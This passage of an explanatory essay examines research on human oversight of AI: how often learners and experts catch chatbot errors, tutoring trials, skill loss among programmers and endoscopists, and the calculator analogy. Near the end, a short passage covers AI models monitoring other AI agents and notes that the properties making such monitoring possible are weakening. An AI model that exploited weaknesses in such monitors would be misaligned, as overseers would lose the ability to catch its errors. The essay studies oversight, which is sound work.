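A pattern with low coverage helps with few errors, and one with a low error ratio makes people avoid many right answers. The researchers chose a minimum error ratio of 0.5, so the model gets at least one in three questions within each pattern wrong.

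They applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. GPT-3.5 had five kinds of problem above the threshold, which accounted for 38 percent of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11 percent. These counts leave out one skill on which accuracy was zero.

A lesson can only help with the errors it covers. A student who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would be on guard against only 11 percent of its errors. If the error ratio were exactly 0.5, she would also distrust two right answers for every wrong one. As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to sum up in a few rules, and a lesson about last year's model may no longer apply.

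The researchers then tested a lesson on 20 people recruited from doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, with an effect size of 0.88. People without graduate training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it, which is encouraging for novices. But no group went through the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from seeing them again.

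The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 60 to 92 percent for elementary mathematics but fell from 50 to 8 percent for machine learning. They seem to have applied some of the descriptions to the wrong questions.

Predicting that a model will struggle with a question is different from noticing an error in its answer. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, similar lessons did not improve the accuracy of people answering questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may rightly expect the model to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question herself. A novice in that position needs another source or has to admit she doesn't know.

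### What expertise adds

Experts can do more, because they can judge the answer itself. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well experienced people catch an AI's errors in an area that calls for judgment. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their scores.

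The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The raters disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and with 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors.

The experts seldom changed their own scores, doing so in 21 percent of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without revising their ratings. But a rater who has already given a sensible score should keep it when the AI's score is wrong. Reluctance to revise protected the experts from planted errors, though it also limited how much they could learn from the AI when it was right.

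Catching 44 percent is better than the 15 percent of errors that learners reported with the statistics chatbot, but the difference doesn't measure the value of expertise. The raters had committed to a score beforehand, and the researchers asked them to assess every AI score. The study also had no novices doing the same task.

The raters also weren't experts in every subject they watched. One biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Working alone, all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI identified the mistake. Years of teaching had not prepared the raters to check that claim, and the researchers had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge of the subject.

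The pupils who judged a robot's maths answers allow a fairer comparison because they all did the same task. Those who had solved a problem themselves caught somewhat more of the robot's errors, but knowing the answer helped them most by making them less likely to judge its correct answers wrong.

Intelligence predicted whether people followed a chatbot's advice in Shaw and Nave's first experiment but not significantly in their second, while trust in AI predicted it in both. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following the chatbot when it was wrong.

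Tiffany Li, who led the statistics chatbot experiment, suggests that teachers might withhold chatbots until students know the basics of a concept, according to Stevens. Most schools settled on a similar order for calculators. Li's suggestion fits her finding that errors did the most harm to learners with the least prior knowledge, but the experiment did not compare students who got the chatbot early with students who got it late.

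## Does learning with AI weaken the ability to check it?

Withholding chatbots until students know the basics, as Tiffany Li suggests, makes more sense if using them earlier gets in the way of learning the basics. Knowing a subject helps people spot errors in it. A student who learns less because a chatbot did her exercises may therefore also become a worse judge of the chatbot. Studies of learning with AI can measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

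- how well people do a task with the tool
- how well they do it later without the tool
- how many of the tool's errors they find

If a chatbot solves every exercise correctly, a student's homework will be perfect whether or not she could have solved any of it herself. Even a student who can solve equations on paper may hand in a chatbot's wrong solution because she didn't read it closely. Most of the trials focused on the second outcome.

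### Practising with a chatbot in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. Students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

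The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints. Its instructions included the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, and a rule against revealing a full solution. For example, if a student had made no progress on finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the tutor was supposed to begin by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

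An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the percentages. On the practice problems, students with only books averaged 28 out of 100. Students with the plain chatbot scored 14 points (48 percent) higher, and those with the hint version scored 36 points (127 percent) higher. On the exam, students who had used books averaged 32. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 5 points (17 percent) lower, an effect size of about −0.2. Those who had practised with hints scored almost the same as the book group, so the hints avoided the loss but produced no measurable gain.

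When the researchers gave the plain chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. It made reasoning errors in 42 percent of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8 percent. High school students should find the arithmetic errors easier to catch, but both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts. Bastani and her co-authors take this as a sign that students were copying the chatbot's answers.

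Compared with having only books, having the plain chatbot raised a student's score on a practice problem by an estimated 36 points if the chatbot always solved that problem correctly, and lowered it by about 9 points if the chatbot always reasoned wrongly. The problems that the plain chatbot got wrong don't seem to have been harder to help with, because the hint version, which had the right solutions, helped about as much on them as on the others. So students with the plain chatbot probably did worse on those problems because they accepted its wrong answers.

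This is the closest the experiment came to testing the third outcome, and it concerns only the practice period. Nobody tested whether students who had practised with the chatbot were later worse at finding its mistakes than students who had practised with books.

The chatbot's errors in reasoning did not significantly lower scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had skipped practising, and less because the chatbot had taught them something false. The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and students who asked this got little practice even when the chatbot answered correctly.

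Students who had used the plain chatbot also did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the hint version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. This could matter for oversight, because a student who overestimates what she knows has less reason to look closely at an answer that seems right.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the loss lasted. All the students attended one school. The hint chatbot also differed from the plain one in both withholding answers and having the correct solutions. A chatbot from late 2026 would rarely get these problems wrong, so it would probably raise practice scores more than the plain chatbot did in 2023, but a student who copied from it would get no more practice than one who copied from the older chatbot.

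### Why the trials of 2026 disagree

Later trials tested tutors that mostly gave hints, and their results range from almost no benefit to a large one. The best result from a school came from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 maths classes at 12 schools, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons, through its Guided Learning feature, which is designed to teach instead of just answering. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests given before and after the eight weeks. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

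The 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Google also makes the tool it tested. But the trial was randomized, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance.

In Tennessee, the gains were much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in maths already attended short remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and does not give answers. Being in one of these grades raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for practice on the same website without AI.

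Almost all the students tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days she practised, and messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

| Trial | How students used the AI | What it gave away | Effect on scores without AI |
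|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | On their own, after a teacher's review | Full answers | −0.20 |
| Turkey, hint version | On their own, after a teacher's review | Hints | −0.01 |
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned and led, for about 15 hours | Mostly guiding questions | 0.26 |
| Tennessee | When they chose to, during supervised practice | Hints and questions | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |

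How much the tutor gives away best explains the difference between the two Turkish groups. It can't explain the gap between Tennessee and Sierra Leone, because both tutors held back answers. Only 2 percent of Gemini's messages in Sierra Leone gave a direct solution.

Teachers probably explain more of that gap. In Sierra Leone, they set the aims of each lesson, wrote the first prompts for students to type, helped pairs who were stuck, and led a class discussion afterwards. Students could hardly avoid using the tutor, and their classes averaged 15 hours with it, 3 more than the researchers asked for. In Tennessee, a teacher or specialist supervised the sessions, but confused students still had to decide to ask for help.

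But the effect of using a tutor more depends on whether students do the thinking. An extra hour with the plain chatbot in the Turkish study would have given students another hour to copy its answers.

Building a chatbot into a course does not guarantee that students will use it as teachers intend. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between university students and course chatbots, several of which had instructions to guide students with questions. Students mainly tried to extract answers. They used optional chatbots mostly around deadlines, and often pasted assignment questions word for word into chatbots that were part of the course. In Sierra Leone, students focused on getting direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations, by volume. They may have behaved differently because they worked in pairs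 during a lesson and had no homework to hand in at the end.

The Sierra Leone result doesn't isolate AI's contribution. The Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and had restructured lessons, while the comparison classes continued as usual. Teachers in both groups had received the same training, but good exercises on the same tablets might have produced part of the gain. Stronger students gained the most. By Google's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, no more than the Tennessee students gained in a year.

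Carefully designed AI tutoring has had encouraging results with older students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by the instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and those with AI tutors gained as much as those with human tutors. Learning with AI can leave people more skilled than they would otherwise have been, but neither result shows whether these students became better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

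### Tutoring that starts from a mistake

In Tennessee, students had to ask the tutor for help, and usually didn't. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested a tutor that stepped in without being asked. They recruited 400 adults who could not yet write an equation for a fencing problem and gave them three more such problems to practise on. In one, a daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but learners can easily forget the gate or add the 10 instead of subtracting it.

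Everyone had to attempt each problem before getting help. One group then saw the correct equation, a second also got a standard explanation, and a third got an AI-written explanation of their particular error. The fourth group chatted with an AI tutor, which withheld the answer and asked questions until they corrected their equation or gave up.

People in the chat group corrected 64 percent of their errors. On a later test of the same kinds of problem, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had received explanations, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. Explanations tailored to a person's error worked no better than standard ones, and neither kind was reliably better than showing only the correct equation. These results fit the generation effect, since people who worked out the correction themselves did better than people who read it.

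The chat sessions took nearly twice as long. Someone who spent the extra time on three more fencing problems might have learned as much, but the experiment had no group that did this. The test also came at the end of a roughly 20-minute session, so the advantage may not last.

Finding one's own mistake is good practice for finding a chatbot's, but the tutor in this case had the correct equation and marked the learners' equation wrong. A user checking a chatbot gets no such warning. The learners therefore practised working out what the mistake was, but not noticing that there was one.

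### Programmers learning a new library

The experiment closest to oversight tested whether people could find errors in code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years of experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps programs do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

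The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The effect size was 0.74. The gap of 17 percentage points is larger than the 17 percent drop Bastani and colleagues found, because theirs was relative to a low score and amounted to 5 points. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

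Shen and Tamkin included quiz questions on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why code fails) because people need these skills to supervise code written by AI. The gap was largest on debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had more practice.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four who began with questions and then handed over the second task averaged 35 percent. The four who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code, which is the part of the job an overseer has to do, had the lowest average, 24 percent.

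The other three patterns had much higher average scores. Seven people asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, three asked for explanations along with the code, and two had the assistant write code and then asked questions until they understood it. These 12 people averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. But they chose how to work, and people who choose to ask about concepts may be better or more motivated learners to begin with, so the result doesn't show that telling everyone to work this way would close the gap.

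The software engineer Sean Goedecke complained, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes programmers "slower and dumber". The AI group was not slower, and a quiz on one library, taken straight after using it, is weak evidence of anyone's general ability. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The researchers also told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them all the same fee, which gave them little reason to learn more than the tasks required. The researchers had not preregistered the breakdown by kind of question, so the debugging result needs to be replicated.

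People in the experiment had to type questions into a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin noticed that composing a question sometimes made participants reread the task and think. Many programmers now use newer assistants that write whole programs with little input, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from these.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The programmers were learning something new, but the best-known study of losing a skill involved doctors who already had one. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system.

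The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The difference was statistically significant and could matter to patients, because a missed adenoma may become cancerous.

No comparison group went without AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the decline. The review lists seasonal variation, longer trends and differences in the patients. Doctors may also have used AI more for some kinds of patient than others, which would change who was left for the unassisted examinations. The researchers adjusted for several such differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

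A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
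| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian researchers did not measure unassisted work while the doctors were using AI, so they could not tell whether the doctors got worse and then recovered.

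The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors comes from only thirteen doctors, so it is compatible with a small rise but also with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. A fall of that size would be nearly as large as the Polish one and would matter to patients.

It is even harder to tell what happened to the less experienced Norwegian doctors. Their examinations after AI came an average of 17 months later than those before it, so they had much more experience by then, yet their adjusted detection rate had hardly changed. AI might have kept them from improving, or they might already have reached a plateau, as trainees in another study did after about 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group of trainees without AI could have shown which explanation was right. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection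 in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI did better later than those trained without it, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

An endoscopist's unassisted skill matters for oversight because she needs it when the AI fails to mark something. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian researchers counted how many of the polyps the AI missed were found by the doctor using it.

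### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good.

Suppose an experienced programmer can diagnose 70 percent of the bugs in a test, but only 55 percent after a year of relying on AI. She has lost some of her skill. Over the same year, a beginner who relies on AI goes from 10 to 55 percent, while beginners without AI reach 70. The beginner has lost no skill but has learned less than the others. Since both end the year at 55 percent, a researcher needs the experienced programmer's earlier score and a comparison group for the beginner to tell the two cases apart.

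The evidence is stronger for failing to acquire a skill. In Turkey and in the Trio experiment, randomly assigned groups did the same tasks, and the groups with an AI that would give full answers learned less. These results don't show that people will never acquire the skill, though, because the researchers tested them within an hour or two. A student who copied answers during one practice session could still learn the topic the following week. If she copies all year, she may not, but nobody has run that experiment. The other trials show that learners can acquire as much skill with AI as without it, or more, if the AI makes them do the work.

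Evidence that people lose skills they already had comes mainly from the Polish study, which was not randomized, and the Norwegian trial did not confirm its finding. The decline in the Polish study is plausible, since most skills fade without practice, but its size and how long it lasts are uncertain.

For oversight, a skill that someone never learned may be a harder problem to notice than one they lost. An endoscopist can check her records and see that she finds fewer adenomas than she used to. A beginner has no such record, and the Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less. Practice may be enough to restore a lost skill, but a beginner has to realize the skill is missing and then find someone to teach it.

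### What happens to error detection

The table shows which of the three outcomes the main studies measured.

| Study | Performance with AI | Skill without AI | Finding the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice scores | Exam straight afterwards | Indirectly, during practice |
| Google | No | Tests before and after | No |
| Oreopoulos and Low | No | The district's regular tests | No |
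| Asher and colleagues | Share of errors corrected in the chat | Test at the end of the session | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Time to finish | Quiz straight afterwards | Debugging questions, but not on the assistant's own work |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | Adenomas found without AI | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Polyps found with AI | Polyps found before and after AI | No |

A loss of skill probably lowers the detection rate, but the size of the drop is hard to predict because the rate also depends on how many answers a person examines. Suppose a programmer who learned without AI recognizes 67 percent of the errors in code she examines, and one who learned with AI recognizes 50 percent, as in the quiz averages. If both examine all the code, the first catches more errors. If the first examines only half of it while the second still examines everything, the first catches about 34 percent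 of the errors, fewer than the second. The quiz could not measure this effect because it asked everyone to look at the code.

Learning with AI could also make people examine its answers less or more. They may stop reading the answers after copying hundreds of correct ones, or, if a few wrong ones have caught them out, read more carefully and know what kind of mistake to expect. It isn't clear which effect is larger, because the experiments on detecting AI errors have conflicting results on whether people with more AI experience are better at it.

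Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning students to learn a subject with or without AI, then giving both groups the same work with an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. The test would have to take place some months after the teaching ended, and students could not be told to look for errors. A third group would also be worth adding, with a tutor that occasionally made mistakes on purpose and told students afterwards which ones they had missed.

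## What does the calculator record predict for human oversight of AI?

Until researchers test directly how learning with AI affects people's ability to catch its errors, forecasts about human oversight must rely on evidence from other tools. Of these, calculators have the longest record in schools. How well that record applies to AI depends on how similar the two tools are.

Many people think AI and calculators are very alike. Technology writers have called language models "calculators for words". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and that AI is a more extreme version of the same thing. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as a useful starting point but insufficient.

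### What a calculator leaves for its user to do

Voinea and her co-authors divide work with a tool into three stages. In the input stage, a person frames the problem and decides what to enter. In the transformation stage, the tool turns the input into a result. In the output stage, the person interprets and checks the result. A calculator takes over only the transformation, while a language model can take over all three stages.

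In the problem about the school that had to transport 391 pupils in 29-seat buses, a pupil with a calculator has to see that she needs to work out 391 ÷ 29, and then that 13.48 means 14 buses. A pupil with a chatbot can paste in the whole question and copy the answer. If the chatbot rounds down to 13, she will notice only if she thinks about the 14 pupils left without a seat, and she has had no reason to think about pupils or seats.

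The three stages describe the kind of use each tool makes easy, but people don't always use a tool that way. A classmate can tell a calculator user which keys to press, and a careful student can ask a chatbot for one integral and do the rest herself. People who type in a calculation themselves may still accept a wrong result, as experiments with rigged calculators showed. But someone who has framed a problem has at least some idea of what the answer should look like. The calculator experiments may therefore understate how many errors people miss when a tool has done everything.

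### Errors that are harder to trace and to see

When a calculator shows a wrong answer, the user has nearly always pressed a wrong key or set up the wrong calculation. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, describes three studies that compared nursing students with and without calculators. In one, calculator use was associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones; another found a slight benefit that was not quite statistically significant, and the third found no significant difference. A nurse checking a dose from a calculator should therefore mainly check how she set up the calculation. A language model can give a wrong answer even to a perfectly framed question, so checking one's own input is not enough.

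A calculator follows fixed rules, so pressing the same keys always gives the same answer. A language model's output usually depends partly on chance, so two answers to the same question can differ. This makes the model less dependable, but asking again will expose some of its errors. It won't expose errors the model makes every time.

A rough estimate will expose many calculator slips, such as an extra digit or a misplaced decimal point. A language model produces its mistakes by the same process as its correct answers, so they often look alike, as with the convincing but wrong explanations that worried Herklotz and colleagues. When the output is a number, the size of an error still affects whether people notice it, and the experienced teachers in the study by Dong and colleagues caught large planted errors more often than small ones.

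A chatbot also gives reasons for its answers. The reasons can help a person check an answer, because a false step is sometimes easier to spot than a false result, but they can also persuade her. Voinea and colleagues point to research on the illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding a complex system much better than one does. People who solve a problem with a device's help may credit their own understanding. An overseer who does this will overrate her ability to check the tool, and she is unlikely to discover this from the errors she misses.

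### The best case for the analogy

Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion piece, argues that calculators broadened mathematics education instead of destroying it, because curriculum, teaching and exams changed along with the technology. It says AI will do the same if teachers design assignments assuming students will use it. The piece offers no data for its claim that today's high school students understand graphing calculators better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago, but it is right that the collapse many teachers feared did not happen.

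The computer scientist William Gasarch (2026), in *Before the ChatGPT-HW debate*, lists other tools that people expected to ruin students, including spellcheckers, encyclopedias and Wikipedia. Some of the predicted losses did happen. He thinks students know less than they used to about how computers work at a low level, and that people have lost the ability to write in cursive. He sincerely asks whether losing cursive is a problem. A skill can fade harmlessly once nobody needs it, but people need the ability to notice a tool's errors for as long as the tool makes errors that matter.

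A better argument for the analogy is that AI is becoming more reliable. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports factual errors in about one in 700 drafted messages. At that rate, a pupil who received ten messages a day would see an error about once every ten weeks. In such lessons, deferring to the AI is nearly as reasonable as deferring to a calculator. But a low error rate in tutoring is little evidence that the same model gives reliable advice on a contract, so the analogy may hold for one task and fail for another, even when the same person asks the same chatbot.

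### Five forecasts

The table gives forecasts for studies published by the end of 2030. The percentages are rough judgments.

| Subject | Forecast | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | Students who use AI in lessons but still practise for themselves will do about as well as other students, or slightly better, on tests without AI. | 80% | Randomized trials lasting a school year or more with an average effect below −0.1 |
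| Error detection | Learners who have not been told that an answer may be wrong will notice fewer than half of an AI's plausible mistakes in what they are studying. | 90% | Experiments in which such learners catch most of these mistakes and reject few right answers |
| Order of learning | Students who learn the basics before using a chatbot will later catch more of its errors than students who use one from the start. | 60% | A randomized comparison, with equal teaching time, in which early users do as well or better months later |
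| Weak and strong learners | AI will narrow the gap in the quality of finished work, but a clear gap in catching errors will remain. | 75% | Studies in which weak learners' work doesn't catch up at all, or in which they catch as many errors as strong learners without more false alarms |
| Incentives | Payment without feedback will raise novices' detection rates by less than ten percentage points. | 75% | Large experiments in which payment alone raises them by more |

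The calculator evidence is strongest on average skill. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons usually did about as well without them as other pupils. Voinea and colleagues read four meta-analyses as showing no general loss of skill at any grade or ability level. That reading fits the averages better than it fits the Grade 4 result or the doubtful figures for the strongest pupils. They also cite four meta-analyses of language models in education, which found moderate to large average gains in achievement. Most of the underlying studies were brief, often only weeks long, and had no follow-up. The longer trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee also found gains, though one was small.

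The forecast depends on students continuing to practise, as pupils in most calculator trials did. The Turkish students who could get full answers from a chatbot did worse on the exam, and other students who use AI that way are likely to do worse too.

Far fewer calculator studies tested whether users notice errors, but their results resemble those with AI. Users let most errors pass, whether the tool was a rigged calculator, a faulty statistics chatbot or a voice tutor for young programmers. Confidence in this prediction is high mainly because such different tools produced similar results.

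People are better at finding errors when they know there are some to find. *VArsity* (2025) describes a university course in which 30 power engineering students had to identify three errors in a solution by OpenAI's 2024 model o1. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. Together they found 50 of 90, or 56 percent. The forecast is therefore limited to learners who haven't been warned that there are errors.

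The word "plausible" could make this forecast impossible to refute, since anyone could call an error implausible once learners had caught it. To test it fairly, researchers would need independent experts to rate how plausible the errors were before any learner saw them.

**Order of learning.** The evidence for teaching the basics first is mixed, despite the idea's popularity. Third-graders who already knew some multiplication lost less by reading answers from a calculator, but the English project that gave calculators to six-year-olds reported good results. Stevens reports that AI errors did the most harm to learners with the least prior knowledge, which favours teaching the basics first. However, nobody has randomly varied when students get a chatbot and then counted the errors they catch.

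Trying a problem first also doesn't always help. One student in the *VArsity* course worked through the problem before looking at the chatbot's solution, reached the same wrong answer and did not know how to proceed. A learner's own attempt exposes a tool's error only when the two answers differ, so the basics she learns first have to include the point the tool gets wrong.

Using calculators improved written computation most among weaker pupils and may have slightly worsened it among the strongest, so calculators probably narrowed the gap in that skill. But students with higher numeracy were more likely to suspect an error when a calculator was rigged. Similarly, a chatbot can bring a weak student's essay close to a strong student's without helping her see what is wrong with it. Her teacher may then find it harder to tell that she needs help.

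Voinea and colleagues also expect AI's effects to depend on the school. In their reading of the calculator research, pupils' gains depended more on good teaching than on access to the device. They think well-resourced schools are more likely to teach students to question AI, while others may use it mainly to save time. That prediction is plausible, but they don't cite a comparison of the two kinds of school.

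**Incentives.** A small prize did not significantly raise suspicion of the rigged calculator. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice by five to seven percentage points. Payment combined with feedback had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but people still depended heavily on the chatbot. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy was 44 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, compared with 50 points without payment and feedback.

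The main reason to doubt this forecast is that the experiments offered small sums. A person with a month's salary at stake might take the time to learn enough to check, or pay someone else to do it.

### When fewer errors slip through but people miss more of them

If AI improves while people get worse at catching its errors, the combined effect depends on both rates. With *e* for the tool's error rate and *d* for the detection rate,

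missed errors as a share of all answers = *e*(1 − *d*).

Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, and the share of its errors that people catch falls from 50 to 15 percent because they trust it more and its remaining mistakes are subtler.

| In 10,000 answers | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors noticed | 500 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 500 | 85 |
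| Missed errors as a share of all answers | 5% | 0.85% |
| Share of errors missed | 50% | 85% |

When errors are independent and about equally harmful, the relevant measure is missed errors as a share of all answers. A student checking practice problems is much better off with the newer tool, even though she has become a worse checker. Checking also becomes less rewarding. She finds one error per 20 answers with the older tool but only one per 667 or so with the newer one, so she will be tempted to stop.

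The share of errors missed matters more when the remaining errors are more harmful. Total harm goes up if a missed error with the newer tool does, on average, more than about six times as much harm as one with the older tool. This could happen if an AI stops making slips in routine letters but still occasionally gets a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten. Total harm also goes up if the improvement leads people to use the tool more than six times as often.

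The error rate can also rise again, for instance because of a faulty update or a new kind of question. If it returns to 10 percent while people still catch only 15 percent of errors, they will miss errors in 8.5 percent of all answers, compared with 5 percent under the older tool. An overseer who seemed unnecessary while the tool worked well would then be needed, but she would be out of practice.

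Systematic errors are harder to judge. If a tool gives the same wrong explanation to 20 students, each with an independent 15 percent chance of noticing, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will. That helps the others only if the student reports the error and somebody corrects the tool. But students on the same course tend to share misconceptions, so their chances are not independent, and an error that matches a common misconception could get past all of them.

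### Could machines do the checking?

People would not need to catch errors if machines could do it for them. In mathematics, one program can check what another generates, although a commenter on Gasarch's post saw an "unbridgeable gulf" between technology whose results people can verify and programs that generate text, code or images.

A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. The checker rejects a proof with one invalid step in 10,000, however reputable its author or persuasive its wording. A person who accepts a checked theorem is still deferring, but with as much justification as someone who trusts a calculator's multiplication.

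In Voinea and colleagues' terms, the checker covers the transformation stage. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant and what follows from it. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that a household's income minus its spending can never be negative, and the AI writes both amounts as natural numbers. The checker will accept the proof because the theorem is correct, but the theorem doesn't rule out debt in the ordinary sense. To notice this, a person needs to know how Lean treats subtraction, and a novice has no reason to suspect that it differs from ordinary subtraction.

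Most AI output has no formal statement to check. Programmers can run tests on code, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. No proof checker can decide whether an explanation will make sense to a confused 12-year-old or whether a bank was fair to refuse a loan. In such cases, a second AI can review the work of the first. If the reviewer catches a share *m* of the errors and a person then catches a share *d* of the rest, the missed errors are

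*e*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*).

If 1 percent of answers are wrong, the reviewer catches 90 percent of those errors and a person catches 15 percent of the rest, then 0.085 percent of answers are errors that nobody catches, a tenth of the figure without the reviewer. But two models trained on similar text may share mistakes, so the reviewer could do much worse on the errors that people also find plausible. Measuring *m* requires knowing which answers were wrong, so experts still need to judge at least a sample. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that developers now commonly use language models to monitor AI agents, but that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

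Machine checking can greatly reduce the number of answers people have to examine. But the judgments it leaves to them, such as whether a proof addresses the right question, tend to require the most knowledge.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives as examples AI that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. These duties do not cover a student who asks a chatbot for homework help, but they may cover a school that uses AI to mark exams.

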